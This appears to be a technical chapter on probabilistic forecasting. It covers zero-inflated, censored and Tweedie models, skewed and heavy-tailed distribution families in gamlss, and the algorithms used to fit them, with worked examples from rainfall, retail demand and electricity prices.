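A censored model starts from an underlying variable y* that can be negative, and sets y = max(0, y*). The zero mass is then F*(0), the probability that y* ≤ 0. If y* is Normal with mean μ and standard deviation σ, this is the Tobit model, and the zero mass is Φ(−μ/σ). For rain, negative values of y* have no physical meaning and only produce the zeros. *Scalable non-separable spatio-temporal Gaussian process models for large-scale short-term weather prediction* (2026) takes this approach and raises the positive values to a power, which makes their distribution skewed.

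The censored model needs fewer coefficients than a two-part model because the same parameters determine both the chance of rain and the amount. But this also restricts how the two can vary. Suppose that y* is Normal with σ fixed at 10 mm. The average amount if it rains is then 10.2 mm on a day with a 30% chance of staying dry, and 4.7 mm on a day with a 90% chance. In a climate where rain is rare but torrential, the forecaster would have to let σ vary or switch to a two-part model.

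Ghazvinian, Zhang and Seo (2020), in *A Nonhomogeneous Regression-Based Statistical Postprocessing Scheme for Generating Probabilistic Quantitative Precipitation Forecast*, compare the two approaches on 26 years of rainfall in 25 subbasins of California's American River. They forecast 24-hour totals up to seven days ahead, leaving out one year at a time for testing. Their two-part model combines a logistic regression with a truncated logistic distribution for the cube root of positive amounts. Their censored model is a gamma distribution shifted left, with everything below zero counted as zero. Both use the average of a weather model's forecasts as their only explanatory variable.

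The two-part model had a better CRPS (continuous ranked probability score, which evaluates the whole forecast distribution) than the censored model at every lead time. The censored model also predicted rain too rarely, which Ghazvinian and colleagues attribute partly to the size of its shift. Their method estimates the shift from past climate and does not adjust it to the day's forecast. This weakness comes from fixing the shift, not from censoring in general. The two models also differed in distribution family and estimation method, so the study does not show how much of the gain came from modeling the zeros separately.

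### The Tweedie family

The Tweedie family produces zeros and positive amounts by a single mechanism. The number of events follows a Poisson distribution, and each event adds an amount from a gamma distribution. If there are no events, the total is zero. The family has a mean μ, a dispersion φ and a power ρ between 1 and 2, with

variance = φμ^ρ

P(Y = 0) = exp(−μ^(2−ρ) / (φ(2 − ρ)))

With a mean of 3 and a variance of 15, for example, the probability of a zero is 47% if ρ is 1.2, 30% if ρ is 1.5 and 5% if ρ is 1.8. Changing μ changes both the probability of a zero and the positive amounts, so the Tweedie is less flexible than a two-part model, in which π has its own equation. *MZ-Rain* (2026), a model for short-range rain forecasts, uses the Tweedie to avoid a separate component for zeros, but still adds a training target for whether it rains.

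Gross and Möller (2024), in *The zero degree of freedom non-central chi squared distribution for ensemble postprocessing*, test another distribution with a built-in point mass at zero. Apart from its scale, it is a Tweedie distribution with ρ = 1.5. They compare it with two censored families on 24-hour rainfall and conclude that it works well.

### Zero-inflated and hurdle models for counts

An ordinary count distribution already gives zero a positive probability f(0). Two extensions change that probability:

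Zero-inflated: P(0) = ω + (1 − ω)f(0), and P(y) = (1 − ω)f(y) for y ≥ 1

Hurdle: P(0) = π, and P(y) = (1 − π)f(y)/(1 − f(0)) for y ≥ 1

The zero-inflated model has two sources of zeros. With probability ω a sale is impossible, perhaps because the item is out of stock, and otherwise the count follows the distribution f, which may still give zero. The hurdle model, a two-part model for counts, treats all zeros alike and can also represent data with fewer zeros than f implies.

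Many zeros are not in themselves evidence of zero inflation. If an item sells 3 units per day on average, a Poisson distribution gives zero a probability of 5%. A negative binomial distribution, which allows a variance larger than the mean, gives 30% if the variance is 15. A zero-inflated Poisson with an extra-zero probability of ω = 0.29 matches both the mean of 3 and the 30%, but its 99% quantile is 9 units, while the negative binomial's is 18. A shop that wants to meet demand on 99% of days would therefore hold twice as much stock under the negative binomial.

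Adding a zero mass also doesn't improve the fit in the upper tail. Ahmad and Hussain (2025), in *Flexible model for varying levels of zeros and outliers in count data*, simulate 500 negative binomial counts, add extra zeros and outliers, and fit a zero-inflated negative binomial. The model fits most of the data well but not the outliers, so they propose a count distribution with heavier tails.

### Evidence from retail demand

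The M5 forecasting competition used daily sales of 3,049 Walmart products in ten stores, or 30,490 series. Ziel (2021), in *M5 Competition Uncertainty*, finds that the variance exceeds the mean in almost all of them. Poisson distributions fitted to the series imply far fewer zeros than the data contain, but negative binomials come much closer.

Ziel then fits seven count families with GAMLSS to the last two years of data. The explanatory variables include past sales, weekday, item and store, and a penalty on the coefficients limits overfitting. Ziel compares the families within 100 groups of similar items using the Hannan-Quinn criterion (HQC), which penalizes extra parameters, as Akaike's criterion does. The benchmark is ARIMA, a standard time-series model. The pinball loss measures the error of each forecast quantile, so lower is better.

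| Family | Average pinball loss | Improvement on ARIMA | Items for which it had the best HQC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative binomial | 0.2105 | 8.4% | 35.5% |
| Poisson | 0.2112 | 8.1% | 0.1% |
| Generalized Poisson | 0.2116 | 7.9% | 29.2% |
| Zero-inflated Poisson | 0.2220 | 3.4% | 5.7% |
| Geometric | 0.2233 | 2.9% | 0% |
| Waring | 0.2386 | −3.8% | 29.6% |
| Double Poisson | 0.2388 | −3.9% | 0% |
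| Best HQC in each group | 0.2058 | 10.5% | |

From the 5.7%, Ziel concludes that only about 6% of items have significant zero inflation that a large variance cannot explain. This may be an underestimate, because the seven families did not include a zero-inflated negative binomial. An item with both extra zeros and a large variance could have been counted under the plain negative binomial. The table also shows that a family that often has the best HQC does not necessarily forecast well when used for every item. The Waring had the best HQC for 30% of items but a worse average loss than ARIMA, while the Poisson almost never had the best HQC but came within 0.4% of the negative binomial's loss.

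In *Intermittent time series forecasting*, Damato, Rubattu and colleagues (2026) test three distributions on more than 40,000 series from five collections: M5, an online shop (UCI), vehicle sales (Auto), car parts (Carparts) and spare parts for the Royal Air Force (RAF). They train a neural network, TiDE, ten times with each distribution as its output: a negative binomial, a Tweedie, and a hurdle model that uses a negative binomial shifted up by one for positive demand. The loss is the pinball loss divided by the pinball loss of a constant historical quantile on the training data.

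For the median, the choice of distribution changed the average loss by at most 0.05. For the 99% quantile, the Tweedie had a lower loss than the negative binomial on all five collections, by 0.13 on M5, 0.97 on UCI and 0.23 or 0.24 on the rest. The hurdle model also improved on the negative binomial at that quantile, by 0.01 to 0.55, and was the best of the three on Auto. Between the median and the 99% quantile, the ranking varied, and on UCI the Tweedie and hurdle models both did worse than the negative binomial at the 90% and 95% quantiles. With a different network, DLinear, the Tweedie was again best at the 99% quantile, but the other results changed. Damato and colleagues therefore recommend choosing the distribution by cross-validation on the quantiles that matter for the application.

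They also fitted simpler models to each series separately, including one with Normal prediction intervals. The table gives the scaled loss for the 99% quantile:

| Collection | Historical quantile | Two-part gamma (iETS) | Negative binomial (GAS-NB) | Tweedie (TweedieGP) | Normal (Markov Walk) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M5 | 1.24 | 1.39 | 2.24 | 1.17 | 3.00 |
| UCI | 7.06 | 7.18 | 6.97 | 7.07 | 8.02 |
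| Auto | 4.16 | 3.10 | 2.73 | 2.62 | 11.02 |
| Carparts | 1.79 | 2.92 | 1.53 | 1.54 | 4.19 |
| RAF | 2.12 | 2.61 | 2.47 | 2.10 | 3.36 |

The Normal was the worst of the five on every collection, but its mean forecasts were as accurate as the best of the others on UCI and RAF, the two collections with the most zeros. The models differ in how they predict the mean as well as in their distributions, so the table does not isolate the effect of the distribution. Damato and colleagues still attribute the poor quantiles to the Normal's shape, since a symmetric distribution cannot combine a short left tail with a long right one.

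Unlike the two count distributions, the Tweedie also allows fractional values, such as sales revenue. But software that offers a "Tweedie loss" may not provide a forecast distribution. According to Damato and colleagues, the version in the LightGBM package only roughly approximates the Tweedie density, and models trained with it return point forecasts.

### Zeros in the middle of the real line

Price changes can be positive, negative or exactly zero. Censoring at zero is unsuitable here because it would turn every price fall into a zero. A two-part model still works if G covers the whole real line:

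F(y) = (1 − π)G(y) for y < 0

F(y) = π + (1 − π)G(y) for y ≥ 0

Suppose the zero mass is 0.35 and 20% of the continuous part lies below zero. The probability of a fall is 0.65 × 0.2 = 0.13, and the probability of a fall or no change is 0.13 + 0.35 = 0.48, so the quantile is exactly zero at every level from 0.13 to 0.48. For a level p below 0.13, the quantile is G⁻¹(p/0.65), and for a level above 0.48 it is G⁻¹((p − 0.35)/0.65). If G is Normal with mean 0.84% and standard deviation 1%, the 5% quantile is a fall of 0.6%, the 25% quantile is zero, the median is a rise of 0.1% and the 95% quantile is a rise of 2.3%.

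*Zero-inflated stochastic volatility model for disaggregated inflation data with exact zeros* (Han and Irie, 2024) applies a model of this kind to components of the consumer price index in the United States, Britain, Germany and Japan. Many of these prices stay the same for months, partly because statistical agencies follow a few fixed products and partly because firms or regulators seldom change prices. Japanese electricity prices, for instance, rarely moved before the market began to open up in 1995. The continuous part of the model is a Normal distribution whose mean and variance drift over time. The logit of the zero probability also drifts, so zeros can come in long runs.

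A model without the zero mass treats each unchanged price as evidence of low volatility and underestimates the size of the changes that do occur. On new data, the model with the zero mass gave better point forecasts and better-calibrated intervals, especially for components with many zeros. A study of intraday electricity prices, described in a later section, also uses a two-part model.

When prices move in whole ticks, another option is a count distribution that allows negative values. *An Intraday GARCH Model for Discrete Price Changes and Irregularly Spaced Observations* (2022) uses the Skellam distribution, which is the distribution of the difference between two Poisson counts. It adds zero inflation because the data contain more zeros than the Skellam predicts.

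### How ties can break a continuous fit

A forecaster who ignores the zeros and fits a heavy-tailed continuous family may get a meaningless result, because the likelihood may have no maximum. Take a Student's t distribution with location 0, scale σ and ν degrees of freedom. Its density is

f(y) = (c/σ) × [1 + y²/(νσ²)]^(−(ν+1)/2)

where c depends only on ν. Suppose that a share p of the observations are exactly zero, and let σ shrink towards zero.

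- At y = 0 the bracket equals 1, so the log density is −log σ plus a constant. It rises without limit.
- At any other y the bracket approaches y²/(νσ²), so the density is roughly proportional to σ^ν. The log density is ν log σ plus a constant, which falls without limit.

The average log-likelihood is therefore approximately

[(1 − p)ν − p] × log σ + constant

Since log σ goes to minus infinity, the average goes to plus infinity when the bracket is negative, that is, when ν < p/(1 − p). This threshold is 0.5 degrees of freedom if a third of the observations are zero, 1 if half are, and 4 if 80% are. A value of 4 would look ordinary in a fitted model. With 300 observations, a third of them zero, and ν = 0.3, each tenfold reduction in σ eventually adds about 92 to the total log-likelihood. The software may stop at a tiny σ and report an excellent fit, but the fitted distribution is a spike at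 zero with extremely heavy tails.

If the software also estimates ν, it can always choose a value below the limit, so even a small share of zeros makes the likelihood unbounded in principle. A lower bound of 2 on ν prevents this as long as fewer than two-thirds of the observations are zero. The Johnson SU has the same problem when its tail parameter is free. The Normal does not, because a nonzero observation lowers the log-likelihood by y²/(2σ²), which grows much faster than −log σ as σ shrinks.

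*Multivariate Student-t Regression Models* (Fernández and Steel, 1997) shows that the likelihood is unbounded for regressions with Student's t errors, and proposes treating each observation as a range of values instead of a point. For a price change rounded to the nearest 0.1%, for example, a recorded zero would contribute the probability of a change between −0.05% and 0.05%. A probability cannot exceed 1, so the likelihood stays bounded. This approach suits zeros that come from rounding. If the zeros mean that nothing happened, a two-part model removes them from the continuous fit.

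## Choosing a skewed or heavy-tailed family

If the residuals of a good Normal model are still skewed or heavy-tailed after the forecaster has dealt with any zeros, the next step is to pick a family with more parameters. For targets that can be positive or negative, such as price spreads, most candidates modify a symmetric distribution. Some skew Student's t, and others transform a Normal variable.

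### Skewing Student's t

The gamlss software has six main versions of the skew-t, labeled ST1 to ST5 and SST. In the formulas below, z = (y − μ)/σ, and t_k and T_k are the density and cumulative distribution function of Student's t with k degrees of freedom.

ST1 and ST2 use a method of Azzalini's. Draw a value Z from a symmetric distribution and an independent value W from the same one. Keep Z if W is less than νZ, and otherwise flip its sign. If ν is positive, most negative values become positive and most positive ones stay, so the result is skewed to the right. The density is twice the original density times the probability of keeping the value:

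ST1: f(y) = (2/σ) × t_τ(z) × T_τ(νz)

ST2: f(y) = (2/σ) × t_τ(z) × T_(τ+1)(νz√((τ + 1)/(τ + z²)))

A negative ν skews the distribution to the left, and ν = 0 gives the ordinary t. As the degrees of freedom, τ, increase, both versions approach the skew-normal, which is asymmetric but has light tails.

ST3 follows Fernández and Steel, whose work on unbounded likelihoods came up in the previous section. Cut a t density at its peak, stretch the right half by a factor ν, and shrink the left half by the same factor:

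ST3: f(y) = 2ν/((1 + ν²)σ) × t_τ(νz) for z < 0, or × t_τ(z/ν) for z ≥ 0

The probability above the peak is ν²/(1 + ν²), which is 50% when ν is 1, 80% when ν is 2 and 39% when ν is 0.8. SST is the same family with μ as the mean and σ as the standard deviation. Its link function keeps τ above 2 so that the standard deviation exists. ST4 joins halves of two different t distributions, with ν degrees of freedom on the left and τ on the right.

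ST5, by Jones and Faddy, starts from a beta variable B, which lies between 0 and 1 and has parameters a and b:

z = √(a + b) × (2B − 1) / (2√(B(1 − B)))

When a and b are equal, z follows Student's t with 2a degrees of freedom. When a is larger than b, the distribution is skewed to the right. The software replaces a and b with ν = (a − b)/√(ab(a + b)) and τ = 2/(a + b).

### Stretching a Normal variable

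The Johnson SU applies a hyperbolic sine, sinh(x) = (eˣ − e⁻ˣ)/2, to a Normal variable. In Johnson's original parameters, with Z standard Normal,

Y = ξ + λ sinh((Z − γ)/δ)

Near zero, sinh(x) is almost equal to x, but further out it grows exponentially. Values near the center therefore keep roughly their Normal spacing, while extreme values move much further from the center. The location is ξ and the scale is λ. A smaller δ makes the tails heavier, and a negative γ skews the distribution to the right. Replacing Z with the Normal quantile Φ⁻¹(p) gives the p-quantile.

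Take ξ = 0, λ = 10, γ = −0.5 and δ = 1.2. The Normal's 99% quantile is 2.326, so the Johnson SU's is 10 × sinh((2.326 + 0.5)/1.2) = 10 × sinh(2.355) = 52.2. The mean and variance also have formulas. With w = exp(1/δ²),

mean = ξ − λ√w × sinh(γ/δ) = 6.1

variance = (λ²/2)(w − 1)(w cosh(2γ/δ) + 1) = 187

The distribution has a standard deviation of 13.7, a skewness of 2.0 and an excess kurtosis of 17. The table compares it with a Normal of the same mean and standard deviation.

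| Quantile | Johnson SU | Normal |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | −21.8 | −25.8 |
| 50% | 4.3 | 6.1 |
| 99% | 52.2 | 37.9 |
| 99.9% | 99.4 | 48.4 |

The Normal overstates the risk of very low values and understates the risk of very high ones. It puts the chance of a value above 52.2 at about one in 2,700 instead of one in 100. But the two distributions almost agree on the chance of a negative value, which is 31% under the Johnson SU and 33% under the Normal.

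The sinh-arcsinh family adds one step. It first compresses the Normal value with the inverse hyperbolic sine, asinh, and then stretches it again. In the version that gamlss labels SHASHo, the quantile at level p is

μ + σ sinh((asinh(Φ⁻¹(p)) + ν)/τ)

If ν is 0 and τ is 1, the two functions cancel and the distribution is exactly Normal. The tails are heavier than the Normal's when τ is below 1 and lighter when τ is above 1. A positive ν skews the distribution to the right. The Johnson SU cannot have lighter tails than the Normal, and it approaches the Normal only as δ becomes very large.

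An older version, labeled SHASH, has a separate parameter for each tail, ν for the left and τ for the right. In *A distributional modelling approach with application to electricity price forecasting*, Ciarreta, Muniain and Zarraga (2026) use this version alongside the Normal and the Johnson SU. They dropped several other families because their fits did not converge.

The skew power exponential families, SEP1 to SEP4, take a symmetric density proportional to exp(−|z|^τ/τ) and skew it with Azzalini's method or by joining two halves. Without skewness, τ = 2 gives the Normal and τ = 1 the double exponential.

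### How fast the tails fall

*Flexible Regression and Smoothing* (Rigby and Stasinopoulos, 2018) classifies tails by how the log density falls as |y| grows. For the Normal, it falls in proportion to y². For the skew-t, it falls as log|y|, so the density itself falls as a power of |y|. For the Johnson SU, it falls as (log|y|)², as in a lognormal distribution. For SHASHo, it falls as |y|^(2τ), and for the skew power exponential, roughly as |y|^τ.

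The differences between these families appear very far out in the tails. The table compares symmetric distributions with the same variance and similar kurtosis. The excess kurtosis is 6 for Student's t with 5 degrees of freedom and for Johnson SU with δ = 1.35, and 5.6 for SHASHo with τ = 0.5.

| Distance from the mean | Normal | SHASHo | Johnson SU | Student's t |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 3 standard deviations | 1 in 370 | 1 in 53 | 1 in 71 | 1 in 85 |
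| Over 6 | 1 in 507 million | 1 in 1,400 | 1 in 1,300 | 1 in 1,700 |
| Over 10 | practically zero | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 19,000 | 1 in 20,000 |
| Over 20 | practically zero | 1 in 3 billion | 1 in 1.6 million | 1 in 610,000 |

Out to ten standard deviations, the Johnson SU produces extreme values at least as often as the t does. A few years of daily data would not be enough to tell the two apart, and even the sinh-arcsinh would be hard to distinguish from them. The choice of family matters more for quantities that depend on the whole tail, such as means and variances.

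A power tail limits which moments exist. For ST2 and ST3, the mean exists only if τ > 1, the variance only if τ > 2 and the kurtosis only if τ > 4. ST1 has the same limits when it is skewed, but its shorter tail falls twice as fast on a log scale. In ST5, the left tail behaves like a t with 2a degrees of freedom and the right tail like a t with 2b, so the smaller of 2a and 2b determines which moments exist. All moments of the Johnson SU, sinh-arcsinh and skew power exponential distributions exist.

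The mean of a skew-t can therefore be unstable even when its quantiles are not. The mean of ST2 is

μ + σ × ν/√(1 + ν²) × √(τ/π) × Γ((τ − 1)/2)/Γ(τ/2)

where Γ is the gamma function. With σ = €10 and ν = 3, the mean is €9 above μ if τ is 5, €13 above if τ is 2 and €37 above if τ is 1.2. The median moves by less than €3 over this range. In *Forecasting the Intra-Day Spread Densities of Electricity Prices*, Abramova and Bunn set the last term of this formula to zero when τ is below 1.05. That avoids enormous numbers, but the result is simply μ, which is not a mean. Reporting the median is safer when the estimated τ is close to 1.

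Simulated averages also converge slowly when a variable has a finite mean but infinite variance. For a t distribution with 1.5 degrees of freedom, halving the typical error takes eight times as many draws instead of the usual four.

A simulated path also feeds each day's value into the next day's equations, which can amplify an extreme draw. In one of Abramova and Bunn's models, the log σ equation includes the previous day's spread with a coefficient of −0.12 per standard deviation. This is harmless in their one-day-ahead forecasts, but in a two-day simulation, a spread 20 standard deviations below average would multiply the next day's σ by 11. The expected σ for the second day would be infinite, because exp(cY) has no finite mean when a skew-t variable Y has a power tail in the direction that increases cY.

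The Johnson SU also has this problem, even though its moments are finite, because its tails fall more slowly than any exponential. The same problem arises when a forecaster models the logarithm of a price with either family and then wants the mean price. With SHASHo, the mean of exp(Y) is finite if τ is above 0.5.

If an outcome has physical or legal limits, cutting off the forecast distribution at those limits makes every moment finite. For example, European day-ahead auctions accept prices only between −€500 and €4,000 per MWh under the rules since 2022, according to Ciarreta and colleagues. The mean can still depend heavily on the estimated tail if the limits are far from ordinary prices.

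### The same letter with different meanings

Often none of the parameters μ, σ, ν and τ is the mean, standard deviation, skewness or kurtosis that its symbol suggests. The table covers the gamlss versions of these families.

| Family | Symmetric when | Meaning of μ | Heavier tails when |
|---|---|---|---|
| ST1, ST2 | ν = 0 | a location, below the mean if ν > 0 | τ falls |
| ST3 | ν = 1 | the mode (highest point) | τ falls |
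| SST | ν = 1 | the mean | τ falls towards 2 |
| ST4 | ν = τ | the mode | ν falls (left tail), τ falls (right tail) |
| ST5 | ν = 0 | a location, below the mean if ν > 0 | τ rises |
| JSU | ν = 0 | the mean | τ falls |
| JSUo | ν = 0 | a location, above the mean if ν > 0 | τ falls |
| SHASH | ν = τ | the median | ν falls (left tail), τ falls (right tail) |
| SHASHo | ν = 0 | a location, below the mean if ν > 0 | τ falls |

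JSU and JSUo are both the Johnson SU distribution, but with opposite signs for ν. JSUo, described in gamlss.dist's *The original Johnson's Su distribution for fitting a GAMLSS*, keeps Johnson's parameters, and the worked example has μ = 0, σ = 10, ν = −0.5 and τ = 1.2 in that form. In JSU, where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation, the same distribution has μ = 6.1, σ = 13.7, ν = +0.5 and τ = 1.2. A forecaster who used these JSU values but kept ν = −0.5 would get the mirror image, with a 1% quantile of −40.1 instead of −21.8 and a 99% quantile of 34.0 instead of 52.2.

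The meaning of τ in JSU has also changed between versions. Under the current formula, the distribution approaches the Normal as τ grows. An older formula on RDocumentation has 1/τ in place of τ, so the distribution approaches the Normal as τ approaches zero. *The Johnson's Su distribution for fitting a GAMLSS*, from gamlss.dist, gives the current formula but still describes the old limit in its text. The package's source code, *R/JSU.R*, matches the current formula. With ν = 0 and τ = 0.5, the excess kurtosis is 1.5 under the old definition and about 4.4 million under the new one.

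A larger τ means heavier tails in ST5 but lighter tails in the other skew-t types. Abramova and Bunn report log τ equations with a constant of 2.11 for an ST1 model and −1.73 for an ST5 model. With the explanatory variables at zero, these correspond to about 8 and 11 degrees of freedom, so the tails are similar. Abramova and Bunn also cap τ at 100 to help the fits converge. That value gives nearly Normal tails in ST1 but about 0.02 degrees of freedom in ST5, far too few for a mean to exist.

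A scale parameter is not always the standard deviation. In the SHASH, for example, the standard deviation is 4σ when ν and τ are both 0.5, although Ciarreta and colleagues define σ as they do for the Normal, where it is the standard deviation. The "scale" of TensorFlow's Johnson SU is not the standard deviation either, as its documentation on Quantargo states. Its "skewness" parameter is Johnson's γ, so a positive value skews the distribution to the left.

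JSU and JSUo are two parameterizations of the same distributions, so without explanatory variables their best fits are identical. The models differ once their parameters depend on explanatory variables. For example, if wind output enters only the ν equation, it changes only the shape in JSU, but in JSUo it also changes the mean and standard deviation.

### Two claims about the skew-t

ST3 and ST4 can be skewed in either direction. Abramova and Bunn exclude them from their comparison because German spreads are often negatively skewed and, they mistakenly write, these types allow only positive skewness. The package manual by Stasinopoulos and Rigby gives ν a log link in both types, which keeps ν positive but does not restrict the sign of the skewness. ST3 is skewed to the left whenever ν is below 1, and ST4 whenever the left tail has fewer degrees of freedom than the right. Rigby and Stasinopoulos's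 summary of the package also lists skewness in both directions for all the skew-t types. Abramova and Bunn therefore did not need to require an identity link for ν. SHASHo met that requirement and was in the package by 2018, but they did not include it.

Their second claim, that the mean of ST1 equals μ, holds only when ν is zero and the mean exists. With ν = 1, the ST1 density is the density of the larger of two independent draws from a t distribution centered at μ, so its mean is above μ. With 4 degrees of freedom, the mean is μ + 0.74σ.

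Mistaking μ for the mean can cause a large error. Abramova and Bunn's constants give μ = €3.68, σ = €6.23, ν = 1.37 and τ = 5.5 for the spread between 8am and noon on a working day, with the other explanatory variables at their averages. The mean of that distribution is about €8.40, more than twice μ.

The wrong formula affects their fitted means and root mean squared errors for ST1, but not their final choice of family, which they based on quantiles. However, leaving out ST3, ST4 and SHASHo narrowed that choice, and their results don't show how those families would have performed.

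### A selection procedure

1. **Check the support.** The families above cover the whole real line. The Box-Cox t and similar families need positive values, and the previous section covers targets with many zeros. The gamlss software can also truncate a real-line family at zero, or turn it into a positive one by taking exponentials.

2. **Check the direction of skewness.** If it may change with the weather or season, ν needs its own equation and a family that can skew either way. This rules out the Gumbel, which is always skewed to the left, and the exponential Gaussian, which is always skewed to the right. If the residuals are heavy-tailed but symmetric, Student's t saves a parameter.

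3. **Match the tails to the use.** Sinh-arcsinh and skew power exponential can have tails lighter or heavier than the Normal's. The Johnson SU is convenient when the forecaster needs heavy tails and a finite mean and variance. A skew-t is a natural choice for very heavy tails if quantiles matter more than means. ST4, ST5 and SHASH allow different rates of decline on the two sides.

4. **Check how the software computes quantiles.** JSU, JSUo and SHASHo have closed formulas apart from the Normal quantile, which every statistics package provides. ST3 needs only t quantiles and ST5 only beta quantiles. Numerical searches for the others can fail. Across roughly 100,000 validation forecasts per family, Abramova and Bunn could not obtain a usable set of quantiles 176 times for ST1, 147 times for ST2, 19 times for SEP1 and 4 times for SEP2. JSU and ST5 never failed.

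5. **Make a shortlist with AIC or BIC.** Both start from −2 times the maximized log-likelihood. The Akaike criterion (AIC) adds 2 for each estimated coefficient, while the Bayesian criterion (BIC, or SBC in gamlss) adds the logarithm of the number of observations. With 1,150 days of training data, that is about 7 per coefficient, so BIC favors simpler models.

6. **Choose on validation data.** Fit the shortlisted families with their full equations and compare their forecasts using a proper score.

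Rigby and Stasinopoulos illustrate the shortlist with the strength of 63 glass fibers. SEP4, SEP3, SHASHo and EGB2 (another four-parameter family) are the top four under both criteria, and their AIC values differ by only 0.7, too little to choose between them. The Johnson SU ranks fifth under AIC, but the two-parameter Gumbel ranks fifth under BIC, because the penalty for each of the Johnson SU's two extra parameters is about 4.1 under BIC and 2 under AIC.

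Abramova and Bunn shortlisted families using AIC calculated without explanatory variables, so they compared the families on the pooled distribution of each spread. As the two-weather example showed, a family can suit the pooled data but be unnecessary once the forecast accounts for the weather. They reduced this risk by keeping six of the seven candidates, and the one they dropped, JSUo, has the same pooled fit as JSU. A narrower shortlist should come from models that already include the main explanatory variables, and it should exclude any fit whose likelihood is unbounded because of ties.

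## Fitting the distribution and handling failures

A four-parameter model has four sets of coefficients, and a forecaster with a rolling window re-estimates them every day. In *Online Distributional Regression*, Hirsch, Berrisch and Ziel (2024) needed 12,816 fits for each method, one for each hour of 534 days of German day-ahead prices. With that many fits, some are likely to fail, so the forecaster needs a reliable algorithm and a plan for when it fails.

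### The RS algorithm

The usual algorithm, RS (named after Rigby and Stasinopoulos), fits a series of weighted regressions, updating one parameter at a time while holding the others fixed. Let η be the sum on the right-hand side of the equation for the parameter being updated. For a scale σ with a log link, η equals log σ.

1. For each observation, compute u, the slope of the log-likelihood with respect to η. A positive slope means that a larger η would fit that observation better.
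2. Compute the curvature w, which is the rate at which the slope falls as η rises. RS often uses the curvature expected under the current model, which is never negative.
3. Form the working response z = η + u/w. This is roughly the value of η that would suit that observation best.
4. Regress z on the explanatory variables with weights w, adding a penalty if the equation has smooth curves or many variables. The fitted values are the new η.
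5. Repeat steps 1 to 4 until this parameter settles, then move to the next one.
6. After the last parameter, compute the deviance, which is −2 times the log-likelihood. Start again with the first parameter, and stop when the deviance barely changes.

gamlss2, a newer version of the gamlss software, has a default tolerance of 0.00001. By default, it runs at most 100 cycles through the parameters and 10 rounds for each parameter within a cycle, according to its manual, gamlss-dev's *GAMLSS Infrastructure for Flexible Distributional Regression* (2024).

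For the mean of a Normal, the slope is (y − μ)/σ² and the curvature is 1/σ², so the working response is y. Step 4 is then an ordinary weighted regression in which volatile days get less weight.

### One update by hand

For log σ in a Normal model, the slope is r² − 1, where r = (y − μ)/σ, and the expected curvature is 2. The working response is therefore

z = log σ + (r² − 1)/2

For four days in the battery example, two with 10 GW of solar output and two with 40 GW, the current σ is €20, so log σ is 2.996.

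| Solar output | Forecast error | r² | Slope u | Working response z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 GW | €2 | 0.01 | −0.99 | 2.50 |
| 10 GW | −€14 | 0.49 | −0.51 | 2.74 |
| 40 GW | −€42 | 4.41 | 3.41 | 4.70 |
| 40 GW | €6 | 0.09 | −0.91 | 2.54 |

All the weights equal 2, so step 4 is an unweighted regression of z on solar output. Solar output has only two levels, so the line passes through the average z at each level, 2.62 and 3.62. The new σ is e^2.62 = €13.7 on the dull days and e^3.62 = €37.4 on the sunny ones.

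A second round gives €10.9 and €31.3. After the fourth round, the values are €10.0 and €30.0, which are the root mean square errors of the two pairs of days. The deviance falls from 36.3 to 34.7 in the first round and to 34.2 in the second, and then hardly changes.

### The CG algorithm

In the Normal model, the expected cross-derivative of the log-likelihood with respect to μ and σ is zero, so updating one parameter does not systematically shift the estimate of the other. Skewed families often lack this property. In JSUo, for example, changing ν also moves the mean, so μ has to change to compensate.

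The Cole and Green (CG) algorithm also uses cross-derivatives, which measure how the slope for one parameter changes when another parameter moves. *Signal Regression Models for Location, Scale and Shape* (2016) notes that RS suits parameters without this dependence and that CG takes more computation.

RS converges more slowly when the parameter estimates are more strongly correlated. Near the maximum, if the estimates of two parameters have a correlation of ρ, each RS cycle multiplies the remaining error by ρ². With a correlation of 0.5, a quarter of the error remains after one cycle. With a correlation of 0.95, about 90% remains, and removing 99% of the error takes 45 cycles. The deviance then falls so slowly that the software may stop too early.

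CG avoids this slow approach but is more likely to diverge when the starting values are poor, so RS is the default. The gamlss2 package can also run a few RS cycles before switching to CG. *A New Generalized Birnbaum-Saunders Regression Model* (2026), which fits a three-parameter family for positive values, reports that RS generally performs better, although CG also works well in most cases.

### Links and starting values

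A log link can produce a very large σ on unusual days. Suppose σ is €10 when an explanatory variable is 0 and €15 when it is 1. When the variable reaches 8, σ is €256 with a log link, but it would be €50 if the effect were additive.

Ziel recommends the logident link as a safeguard:

g(σ) = log σ if σ ≤ 1, and σ − 1 if σ > 1

Effects multiply when σ is below 1 and add when it is above 1. The switch depends on the units, so a model in euros and one in cents will behave differently. The softplus link in gamlss2 has a similar purpose and sets σ = log(1 + e^η). Hirsch and colleagues add 0.5 to this in their simulations to keep σ away from zero, and report that doing so makes the estimates much more stable.

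*Simulation-based Forecasting for Intraday Power Markets* (Hirsch and Ziel, 2022) uses the link log(τ − 2) for the degrees of freedom τ of a skew-t. This link keeps τ above 2, so the variance is finite, but it can still be very large. At 2.01 degrees of freedom, the standard deviation of a Student's t is 14 times its scale parameter. A minimum of 3 degrees of freedom would limit the ratio to 1.7.

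Simple starting values often work. *A New Generalized Birnbaum-Saunders Regression Model* starts the location at the median of the target, the other two parameters at fixed constants and the coefficient of every explanatory variable at zero. More elaborate starting values did not improve its results. For a distribution family that is hard to fit, a forecaster can fit a Normal first, use its μ and σ to start a model with constant shape, and then let the shape vary. In a rolling window, the previous day's coefficients are a natural choice of starting values.

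Starting σ too high is safer than starting it too low. If σ in a Normal model starts ten times too small, r² averages 100, so the first update adds 49.5 to log σ, which multiplies σ by about 3 × 10²¹. Each later update can lower log σ by at most 0.5, so the algorithm needs almost 100 rounds to recover, compared with about seven if σ starts ten times too large. The Normal example in the gamlss2 manual starts σ at the standard deviation of the target, which is usually too high because it includes variation that the explanatory variables can explain.

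### Choosing variables for several equations

The equations for μ and σ need the most attention. Ziel explains that σ measures deviations from μ, so any error in the μ equation adds to the uncertainty of the σ equation. Overfitting is therefore a greater danger for σ than for μ, and often greater still for the shape parameters. Hirsch and colleagues add that a bad model for μ ruins the estimates of σ, while a bad model for σ does less harm to the estimates of μ. This suggests choosing the μ equation first and using fewer variables in each later equation.

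Stepwise selection adds or removes one variable at a time and keeps the change if it improves a criterion such as AIC or BIC. The selected model is easy to read, but the search can be slow. With 30 variables in each of four equations, there are 120 coefficients, and getting down to 20 by trying every possible deletion at each step takes about 7,000 fits. With a rolling window, most forecasters would have to run the search once and keep the same variables in later windows.

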